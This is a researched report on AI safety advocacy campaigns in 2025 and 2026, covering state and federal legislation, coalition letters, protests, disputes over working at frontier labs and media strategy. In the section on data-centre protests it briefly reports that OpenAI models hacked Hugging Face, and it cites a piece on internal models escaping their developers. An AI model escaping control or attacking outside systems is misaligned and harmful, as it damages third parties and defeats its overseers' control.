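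The 99 to 1 vote overstates the Senate's opposition to the moratorium. Shortly before the collapse, a reporter counted three likely Republican votes against it. Every Democrat opposed it, so with 53 Republicans in the Senate, a fourth Republican vote would have been enough to remove it. Once Blackburn abandoned the compromise, Cruz could not win, and senators had no reason to go on record supporting an unpopular measure that was going to fail. Even Cruz voted to remove it. In *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Brown and O'Brien (2025) quote Cruz as saying that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. His claim was self-serving, but probably closer to the truth than the final vote suggests.

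### Preemption returns

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn with the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Demand Progress gathered more than 250 organisations for its opposing letter, its longest list of signatories. Whistleblower organisations argued in a separate letter, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), that preemption would threaten state protections for employees who report dangers inside AI companies. A specialised letter like this can reach an official who has already heard the general case. The defence bill text released on 7 December left preemption out.

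On 11 December, four days after the campaigners' victory, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The coalition had built its campaign around votes in Congress, and the order didn't require one.

In spring 2026 advocacy groups targeted a single Democrat, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who was negotiating a federal bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Demand Progress, Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Public Citizen, the youth group Design It For Us and a local branch of Indivisible started a petition among Massachusetts voters. Encode reported that it had more than 3,800 signatures at launch. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) published a letter that named the Massachusetts laws at risk, including one against deepfake pornography. Trahan went ahead,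 even though a member of Congress has more reason to listen to constituents than to national groups.

The result was a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the two published on 4 June. It was a more serious offer than the 2025 moratorium. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the largest developers would have to publish safety plans, disclose risk assessments before releasing a model, and hire independent auditors every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use AI.

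The 130 groups that wrote on 18 June accepted that parts of the draft were worthwhile, but said Congress could pass them separately. They mainly argued that nobody can separate development from use. If a state forbids a chatbot to help build a bioweapon, the company has to train the model differently, and training is development. A company could therefore challenge almost any rule about how an AI system behaves. The groups cited a California bill to keep risky chatbots away from children. Although the bill regulated deployment, critics had objected that companies would have to change how they train their models.

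They also argued that preemption would work even if companies lost in court, because a state attorney general with a small budget might drop a case rather than spend years fighting some of the richest companies in the world.

The point about lawsuits is the more convincing of the two. The draft preserved general laws on consumer protection and civil rights, and a judge might well read "development" narrowly. The coalition cited an Arkansas law that requires self-driving cars to be able to cross railway lines safely before they may operate, which looks much like a rule about use rather than development. But nobody would know until a court ruled, and the uncertainty would favour whichever side could wait longer.

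The two sides also disagree about whether there is a patchwork of state laws. The coalition wrote that states had passed an "exceedingly small number" of regulatory bills and had deliberately made them compatible. CCIA counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone. Both can be right, because CCIA counts AI laws of every kind and the coalition meant only the few that regulate AI companies. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is weaker because it depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

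The coalition had changed since 2025. ARI and Encode, which signed the first letter, did not sign the 2026 one, and neither did the Future of Life Institute. ARI's president, Brad Carson, objected separately, as did the union federation AFL-CIO, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The new signatories included campaigns against human trafficking and sexual exploitation, several groups of bereaved parents, and the Alliance for Secure AI, led by Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative.

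Two days before the coalition wrote, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states sent their own letter opposing the three-year freeze. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that Democrats leading a House commission on AI said the draft could not be a basis for "productive dialogue". On the right, Representative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

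Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains the split as a way to avoid sending one huge bill through as many as eight committees. The part on frontier AI became the FRONTIER Act in July. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would keep state rules protecting minors. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which any state law stronger than the federal one would stand.

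This is very close to what the coalition had requested in June, when it asked Congress to set a strong federal floor and let the states build on it. But the letter explains little of the change. Trahan announced it 16 days after an election that gave Democrats both houses of Congress, when they no longer needed to offer as much to Republicans or the industry. The coalition probably helped by keeping the demand for a floor in front of Democrats until they were strong enough to insist on it. The change is not yet secure. The FRONTIER Act is not law, and Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

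### What California and New York gave up

All these letters defended state laws, and the laws on frontier AI exist because their supporters first accepted the defeat of California's SB 1047. The bill, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their models and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Center for AI Safety blames the veto on pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbyists. The AI Now Institute, which usually focuses on present-day harms, also thought the resistance was out of proportion. Its *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes the bill as baseline documentation and review for a very narrow class of models.

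Newsom then appointed a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, turned those recommendations into law in 2025.

| Law | Outcome | What developers must do, or would have had to do | Industry position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed, September 2024 | Build in shutdown controls, hold back unreasonably risky models, undergo audits | OpenAI and much of the industry opposed |
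| SB 53, California | Signed, September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and risk reports, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Anthropic endorsed |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed, December 2025 | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | A software trade group asked for its withdrawal |
| SB 315, Illinois | Signed, 2026 | Publish safety practices, report incidents within 72 hours, undergo outside audits | OpenAI and Anthropic supported |

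The core alliance changed less between California's SB 1047 and SB 53 than the text of the bills did. Encode and campaigners from the Economic Security Project sponsored both. The third sponsor was the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm for SB 1047 and the Secure AI Project, another safety group, for SB 53. Encode's Nathan Calvin had come from the Center's lobbying arm. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women had already supported SB 1047, so a lack of partners outside AI does not explain that bill's veto. The important new supporter of SB 53 was Anthropic, a company the law would regulate. Its endorsement made it harder for others to claim that no developer could accept the rules.

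Winning that support meant giving up the power to stop a release. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it handles catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The company must not lie about those risks, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. But it can still release a model even if outsiders consider doing so reckless.

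New York made a similar compromise later in the legislative process. The legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Governor Kathy Hochul had that clause removed before signing. The act's sponsor, Alex Bores, later ran for Congress, which made the law better known than its contents might have.

Calvin defends this kind of law, arguing that transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection improve safety without restricting companies very much. Lawmakers have also built on it. Illinois added outside audits, which SB 1047 had included and SB 53 lacks, and this time OpenAI joined Anthropic in supporting the bill. The Obernolte-Trahan draft used nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as California. But none of these laws has brought back the ban on risky releases, and the companies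 might not support one that did.

### The conservative letter to Trump

Humans First asked for that kind of power in its letter of May 2026. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists signatories including Bannon, the group's chair Amy Kremer, Steinhauser, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, the activist Ryan Girdusky, and dozens of pastors and regional organisers. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, an established AI safety group, also signed.

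Trump's supporters wrote their letter for one reader. It praised America's greatness, attacked "unelected elites" who experiment on the public, and compared advanced AI to nuclear material and aircraft, which the government already controls. It left out racial bias, workers' rights and most of the other issues in Demand Progress's letters. Its demand was also much stronger. Unions and consumer groups were asking Congress to leave state laws alone, while Trump's supporters wanted to require federal approval of models before release.

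The letter was well timed, because the White House was already considering an executive order on testing. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett had compared the idea to the approval of new drugs. But on 21 May, three days after the letter, Trump called off the signing of an order that contained only voluntary controls, according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) credits technology billionaires with the reversal. On 22 May the Future of Life Institute released a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release.

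The order that Trump eventually signed kept testing voluntary. The America First Policy Institute, another pro-Trump group, welcomed it in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, so the White House had conservative support for the weaker version. Bannon and his allies had been effective in 2025 because they could persuade one senator in a close contest. In 2026 they had to persuade the president, who was hearing directly from wealthy opponents and did not face another election.

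Some people who favour regulation have doubts about requiring approval before release. In an article that Encode reproduces, Helen Toner of Georgetown University points out that many of the worst risks come from models that companies use internally before release. A slow approval process would lengthen the period in which only the company has access. Calvin warned that official approval could make people less watchful afterwards. Thierer raised a constitutional problem, since American courts are hostile to rules that require permission before publishing, and a model's output may count as speech. Toner's objection is the most serious for anyone worried about loss of control, because a rule about release would not stop a company from running a dangerous model internally.

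### ControlAI and the British Parliament

ControlAI seeks support from legislators themselves, rather than gathering organisations to sign a joint letter to influence them. Its staff brief members of Parliament on the risk of extinction and then invite them to support a short public statement.

The 110 or so who have signed are about half of those it briefed, a success rate few lobbyists would expect from strangers. But members who agree to a meeting about AI risk are likely to be more interested than those who decline, so the rate does not show that the briefings changed the minds of half the members who attended. The signatories make up less than a tenth of the two Houses of Parliament combined, and members of the House of Lords do not answer to voters.

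The statement's wording makes it easier for MPs to sign. Its only demand is binding regulation, which Labour's 2024 election manifesto had promised for the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. Labour MPs could therefore sign without defying their party, and opposition MPs could sign to embarrass the government over an unkept promise.

One advantage of this method over the American letters is that when a bill comes, ControlAI will know which members have already taken a public position and can ask them to vote accordingly. Until then, the signatures do not commit members to any particular clause.

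### Brussels and the United Nations

European groups have had the opposite experience, as they have a law but little access to the people applying it. About 150 civil society organisations worked together on human rights protections in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, according to CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*. The European Commission has since proposed delaying some provisions and weakening others, under pressure from the industry and the Trump administration.

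The Act provides for an Advisory Forum of civil society, companies and researchers to advise the officials who apply it. Applications closed in September 2025. Seven months later the Commission's AI Office had neither announced the members nor held a meeting, so 30 organisations and five individuals wrote to its head. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) coordinated the letter, and Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* reproduces it. The signatories included Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and disability and anti-racism groups, but no organisation devoted mainly to catastrophic risk.

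They asked the AI Office to set up the Advisory Forum, publish a timetable and make it easier for civil society to take part in other ways. While the forum did not exist, the Commission discussed changes to the AI Act in "Reality Checks" with a small group drawn mostly from industry, as ECNL's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) complains. Groups without staff and contacts in Brussels had little chance to object before the changes were drafted.

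A letter could influence even less at the United Nations, where the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, was a forum for discussion and could not make binding rules. Before it met, the children's rights organisation 5Rights persuaded more than 100 organisations and experts, including Save the Children and Amnesty International, to back ten measures. 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children* lists "precertification" first. Companies would have to show that a system affecting children was safe before selling it, which is the Humans First demand applied to fewer products and a more sympathetic group.

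5Rights argued that governments had already accepted these duties by signing the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. It could also cite a consultation of more than 1,100 children in 49 countries. However, the children's biggest worry, named by 68%, was the spread of fake information, which is not the kind of harm that precertification would most obviously prevent.

Five other civil society coalitions reviewed the meeting afterwards in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They found few opportunities for direct exchange with governments and too few women and Indigenous people among the speakers. Some of their requests were basic, such as help with visas and two weeks' notice of changes to a panel. They also made a very long list of policy demands, ranging from mineral extraction to biological weapons. The list included every coalition's concerns, but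 its breadth would have made it hard for a diplomat to choose one demand to support.

In a CIVICUS survey of civil society groups, only 17% of respondents said their organisations tried to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated, and about a third said they would like to. Respondents blamed a lack of money and expertise, secrecy about where governments use AI and, in some countries, fear of retaliation. A coalition of 100 or 150 signatories is therefore likely to over-represent groups that already have staff for this work.

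### Pressure from constituents

Letters from organisations carry more weight when legislators expect voters to back them. In 2025, Bannon's audience supplied some of that voter pressure by phoning legislators. The AI safety groups have no comparable audience, and Humans in Control is trying to organise volunteers as a substitute.

The group's trained volunteers recruit and lead their own teams, a method organisers call a snowflake model. This is meant to make people loyal to one another as well as to the organisation, so that they keep turning up after the first meeting. In August 2026 the founder, Vael Gates, handed over to Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org with long experience of this kind of organising. The group called a national day of action for 14 November, when volunteers would give presentations about AI risk in their own towns.

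Its immediate goal is to get whoever wins the presidency in 2028 to take executive action on AI in early 2029, so it prefers early-primary states to the districts of committee chairs. In a small state, a few dozen informed people can question a candidate repeatedly when the candidate badly wants their votes, but this approach is poorly suited to stopping a bill within a week.

The organisers acknowledge that the plan could fail. Local groups may grow too slowly to matter by 2028, or conservatives may not trust them. Volunteers who join because of data centres or chatbots may never care much about systems that escape human control, and some may end up campaigning for policies that do nothing about that danger. The group tries to prevent this with training and clear messages. Demand Progress avoids the same problem by asking for signatures on a single point, but a volunteer giving up evenings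 for two years needs a fuller reason than a signatory does. Humans in Control says it is too early to judge whether its volunteers will stay and run teams without close help from staff.

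## Disagreements among allies

Organisations that campaign together against the same opponent can disagree about which harms matter, what counts as winning, and whether any AI company deserves their support.

### Present harms and extinction

Many people in AI ethics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes and lets companies put off answering for them. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called this a common sleight of hand in the industry. She said executives "position accountability right out into the future" by talking about a hypothetical AI smarter than humans at most tasks. West also distrusted proposals to license developers, because a licensed company could carry on as before without facing real liability when its systems went wrong.

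Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, repeated the charge in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning of catastrophe. She argued in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that such warnings are more comfortable for Silicon Valley than questions about data centres, mass surveillance or the military AI that already helps to kill people.

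Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, apply the charge to race. They argue that whoever defines catastrophe also decides whose suffering counts as one, and that AI safety has left out anti-Black racism. They build on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argued in 2024 that much of the movement's thinking descends from eugenics through ideologies such as transhumanism and effective altruism. In Gebru and Torres's account, people who believe AI could bring either utopia or apocalypse hurry to build it first. Silva and Oduro also quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

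They then used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics research. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

Part of this gap follows from the method. The model had to put each paper in a single category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would nearly always count as ethics. The growth of safety research also doesn't show that ethics research shrank, because the conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. Silva and Oduro make a stronger case about the safety policies that AI companies publish. Most of these policies set thresholds at which the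 company must act for weapons, hacking and loss of control, but none for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are the two exceptions they found.

The safety side's best reply to the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is that people can care about both. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point against a Nature editorial that told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests the charge premise by premise. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

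In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defends the motives of those who give the warnings. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent. He adds that the company leaders now giving these warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. This is good evidence that they are sincere, but West's complaint also covers sincere executives, who can delay accountability just as well.

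Evidence might resolve some of the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and found that optimists and pessimists about extinction differ mainly over forecasts and causal claims. Silva and Oduro's objection is harder to settle with evidence because it concerns what deserves to be called a catastrophe.

### The distraction experiments

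The charge also implies something about ordinary people: that those who hear about extinction will worry less about bias or job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, whom they recruited through the survey platform Prolific and balanced for gender and ideology:

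- **Study 1**, February 2024: 3,000 Americans.
- **Study 2**, May 2024: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- **Study 3**, June 2024: 4,800 Americans.

Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated harms on one or more of three measures: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

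The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of getting an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
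| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause it. It didn't consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 it raised that concern. The only result that suggests distraction is the lower impact rating in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. Participants in every group in Study 3 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

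The experiments measured opinions after a handful of headlines, so they can't show the effects of years of news coverage. The clearest effects were also on the capability question, which Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect mixed up likelihood and impact. Participants could rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a legislator with time for one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the study leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

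AI safety campaigners can therefore say with some confidence that warning people about extinction won't make them forget about bias or lost jobs. The study doesn't address West's argument, which was about how companies escape liability.

### The London march

In February 2026 the two camps marched together in London. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns on AI's existing harms, and others. The marchers walked past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in King's Cross. The two groups attended in equal numbers, which would have made it hard for either to treat the march as its own.

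PauseAI UK counted about 300 people at the march, which it describes as the largest protest so far to deal only with AI's risks. About a year earlier, its biggest protest had drawn fewer than 50. MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal all covered the march.

PauseAI UK considers the march a great success for cooperation between the camps, but the group still puts future AI first. It regards job losses and autonomous weapons as important in themselves and also as a step towards confronting extinction, and AI ethics groups resent this kind of ranking. PauseAI UK is assembling a coalition for its later campaign for a British law on AI liability. That campaign will be a harder and perhaps more useful test of cooperation, because the camps could march together without agreeing on a law. West feared that licensing would let companies avoid liability, and the Pro-Human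 Declaration demands liability too.

### Campaigners against data centres

On 18 July 2026 Americans held 142 protests against data centres in 42 states, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. The conservative group Humans First coordinated them. People who live near planned sites complain of higher electricity bills, noise, air pollution and heavy use of water, and very few of their complaints concern superintelligence.

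Blocking a site may do little to slow dangerous AI. The developer can build in another county or country, or rent space in somebody else's data centre. Anthropic alone has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, according to a list by Encode's Nathan Calvin that AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A company that does run short of computing power might ration its customers before it slows its research. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face that summer ran on existing machines, so stopping a planned site would not have prevented the attack.

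A moratorium across many states would have more effect than a narrower one, since companies would have fewer places to go. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year halt to large new data centres, and other states were considering similar laws. But Humans First opposes state and national bans and wants each community to decide. If a town then accepts a data centre in return for cheaper power and less noise, the decision has been made locally, as Humans First wanted, and the developer can still build.

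Some AI safety advocates join in anyway because local anger brings out people they could not reach on their own. The Center for AI Safety suggests that if opinion keeps turning against AI, voters may support other measures that do control its pace. The Center has an interest in this theory because it started Humans First. Politicians have noticed the anger, which helped several Democrats win in Virginia and Georgia in 2025, according to Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*.

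The risk is that politicians satisfy these voters with a law like the Ratepayer Protection Act, which could lower their bills without changing AI development. The alliance therefore makes most sense if campaigners use the protests to introduce people to a second demand, but there is little evidence yet of how many protesters would accept one.

Groups with different concerns sometimes take up the argument about safety too. On 12 November Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, and the Heat Initiative, which works on child safety, joined the student campaign Irreplaceable and the Alliance for Secure AI in suing five AI companies. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of building systems without understanding them or knowing how to control them.

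### Staying at the companies or leaving

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew wide attention to an argument over whether people who fear AI should help to build it. Coxon said that colleagues understood the danger but trusted nobody else to act responsibly, so they felt they had to reach superintelligence first. Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026) also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Hubinger stayed at the company, though he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

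On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, asked safety-minded staff at frontier companies to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with getting the next model ready to ship. Each company believes that only it would use the technology morally, and Bengio thinks none of them is prepared to build it safely. But he concedes there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Bengio is also recruiting researchers for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, which had just won more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments.

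In an essay against what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), Alexander argued for staying. Mowshowitz summarizes the argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander would prefer a negotiated global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. In that case, he thinks humanity's best hope is for the companies most worried about the danger to get ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. If those companies stop, or their most worried employees leave, he expects less careful people to build superintelligence.

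Three replies followed within a month:

- Mowshowitz agrees that campaigners should prepare for the pause to fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks that people who resign and raise the alarm make a pause more likely, and that few advocates actually want every company to stop whatever its rivals do.
- Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a more limited pause. A company would stop trying to make its models more capable, move the researchers to alignment and products, and start again if its rivals didn't follow.
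- Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, compares Alexander's fallback plan with that of nationalists who want America to dominate AI. Both groups believe that "we are the good guys" and so must build powerful AI first. Buterin, who is also the Future of Life Institute's biggest donor, thinks that Bay Area intellectuals have moved from building large coalitions to building small ones.

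Buterin's objection matters most to a movement that wants churches and unions as allies, because Alexander's fallback would require those groups to trust a few companies in which they have no say. Irving's plan is probably the easiest for a company to accept, but the company would still have to judge from unclear evidence whether its rivals were slowing down.

Nobody has shown whether resigning or staying does more good. Coxon's resignation made news around the world, but the Associated Press reports that the companies used it to present themselves as cautious just before selling shares to the public. In November, Coxon admitted being unsure about the decision and said that staying to do safety research might have had more impact, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Coxon also conceded that keeping shares in OpenAI, another former employer, made the argument harder to make.

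Staff who stay can organise too. In July more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The letter would have meant less from former employees. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes a third course, joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe the companies' systems are. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* argues for pressure from inside and outside at once, because companies fear losing the staff they need. If so, those who stay have more influence just after others leave.

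### Anthropic as partner and target

Campaign groups face a similar choice about whether to work with the company that seems most responsible, which for many has been Anthropic. Cooperation can help pass laws, as Anthropic's endorsement did with California's SB 53. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also points to the delayed release of its Mythos model, strict filtering of dangerous biology, and a dispute with the Defense Department over how the department may use Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz accepts that the company gave up a good deal by making these choices.

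Calvin, who had worked for SB 53, became one of Anthropic's critics in autumn 2026. His complaints include the company's heavy spending on automated AI research, its decision in February to drop a promise to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards, and a draft federal bill it had shared with congressional offices. Wiblin reports that the bill would have overridden most of the main state laws on frontier AI, including California's. The federal government could have halted a model's training only by proving an imminent risk to a court in Washington, and the order would have expired after 45 days.

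Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that Congress should override state laws only with a very strong federal standard, and promised to revise the draft bill. Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but still finds the bill unacceptable. The episode shows that a company can be a real ally to campaigners on one law and oppose them on the next.

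The dispute became public on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Tegmark, who signed, told the newspaper that Anthropic's leaders warn in public about self-improving AI while promoting it to investors as a competitive advantage. The number of signatories grew from about 80 to more than 1,000. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that they included people who want AI to advance faster, among them a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI.

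Such a mixed group could agree that Anthropic was reckless without agreeing on what the company or anyone else should do. The statement makes no specific demand of any government. The share sale went ahead the next day, raising more than $81 billion and valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion.

The Center for AI Safety argues that safety groups had long held back from criticising Anthropic because they depend on its leaders for money and careers. It exaggerates when it calls those leaders "roughly" the field's only funder, because Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute's main donor also supply much of the money. But Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so their influence is likely to grow.

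People who want all frontier development to stop have less reason to choose between companies. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told The Indian Express that regulation is not enough and called for an immediate, indefinite international moratorium. Amodei wants AI development to slow but not stop. Opponents of both have used the split. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile commentary, portrays one side as wanting Anthropic to control AI and the other as wanting the state to control it, and claims that ordinary people would lose their freedom either way.

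### Hunger strikes and nonviolence

Campaigners who oppose the companies also disagree about how to confront them. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's London office. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers also stopped.

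By March 2026 Hassabis had informally agreed to something similar, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*. The campaign StopTheRace.ai therefore left DeepMind out of its planned protest at the offices of major AI companies, where it would ask for the same commitment. Nobody has shown that the hunger strike changed Hassabis's mind, and a promise that depends on every competitor is easy to make. Alexander thought the request was reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that the protest would mostly raise awareness.

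Hunger strikers harm nobody else and are plainly sincere, which helps when critics dismiss talk of extinction as marketing. But hunger strikes may seem extreme to the parents and churchgoers whom other campaigners are trying to recruit. Stop AI, a small Californian group, has gone further by blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices, which led to arrests. It describes its methods as nonviolent civil resistance.

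PauseAI UK makes an "absolute commitment to non-violence" and tries to sound more measured than most protest groups. Many of its members are new to campaigning, which it believes makes it more appealing to people who usually avoid politics. Most studies of whether a radical flank helps or hurts a movement's moderates are about other causes, such as climate change. If an AI disaster frightened the public, PauseAI UK plans to be more disruptive, protesting every day outside Downing Street and at every event the prime minister attends until the government opens talks on a global pause.

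## Getting into newspapers, television and bookshops

Marches, hunger strikes, letters, books and resignations give reporters an event to cover. Campaigners need such events because their main claim, that AI might one day kill everyone, is a forecast. Newspapers won't report the same forecast every week without something new, such as a warning from a famous scientist.

### What reporters can use

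The most dependable thing to offer reporters is a new document or figure. When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, it released a poll at the same time, so they had a percentage to print as well as a list of names. Groups that can't afford polls can look for material in technical papers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a training event in Berkeley where panellists recommended the AI companies' own research as a source of stories.

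The speaker matters as much as the material, especially when the speaker has something to lose or is someone the audience doesn't expect. In February 2026, a single resignation from Anthropic was enough for a national television item, Good Morning America's *Top AI researcher warns 'world is in peril'* (2026). Jacob Coxon's resignation from the same company seven months later got far more coverage. Quotable claims can also lose their context. The February headline used four words from the researcher's letter as a warning about AI, but the letter attributed the peril to a whole series of connected crises, of which AI was only one.

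Some speakers prepare lines that reporters can easily quote. At a panel Senator Bernie Sanders held in the Capitol in April 2026, FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark told the audience to visit the Washington zoo and ask whether the smartest species was the one in the cages. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) printed that line and another, that AI is less regulated than sandwiches.

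Campaigns also have to decide who gets the story first. An exclusive gives one outlet the material before its rivals. Campaigns usually offer one in the hope of getting more coverage from that outlet, but other outlets may then ignore a story a competitor has broken. An embargo avoids this by letting many reporters read the material early if they all agree to hold it until the same hour. Both need a date, and if no vote or summit is coming up, a campaign can create one by publishing something.

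### Three statements, 2023 to 2025

Three short texts brought AI risk more coverage than almost anything else campaigners had written. FLI organised the first and third, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the second.

| | March 2023 letter | May 2023 statement | October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words | 30 words |
| Demand | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
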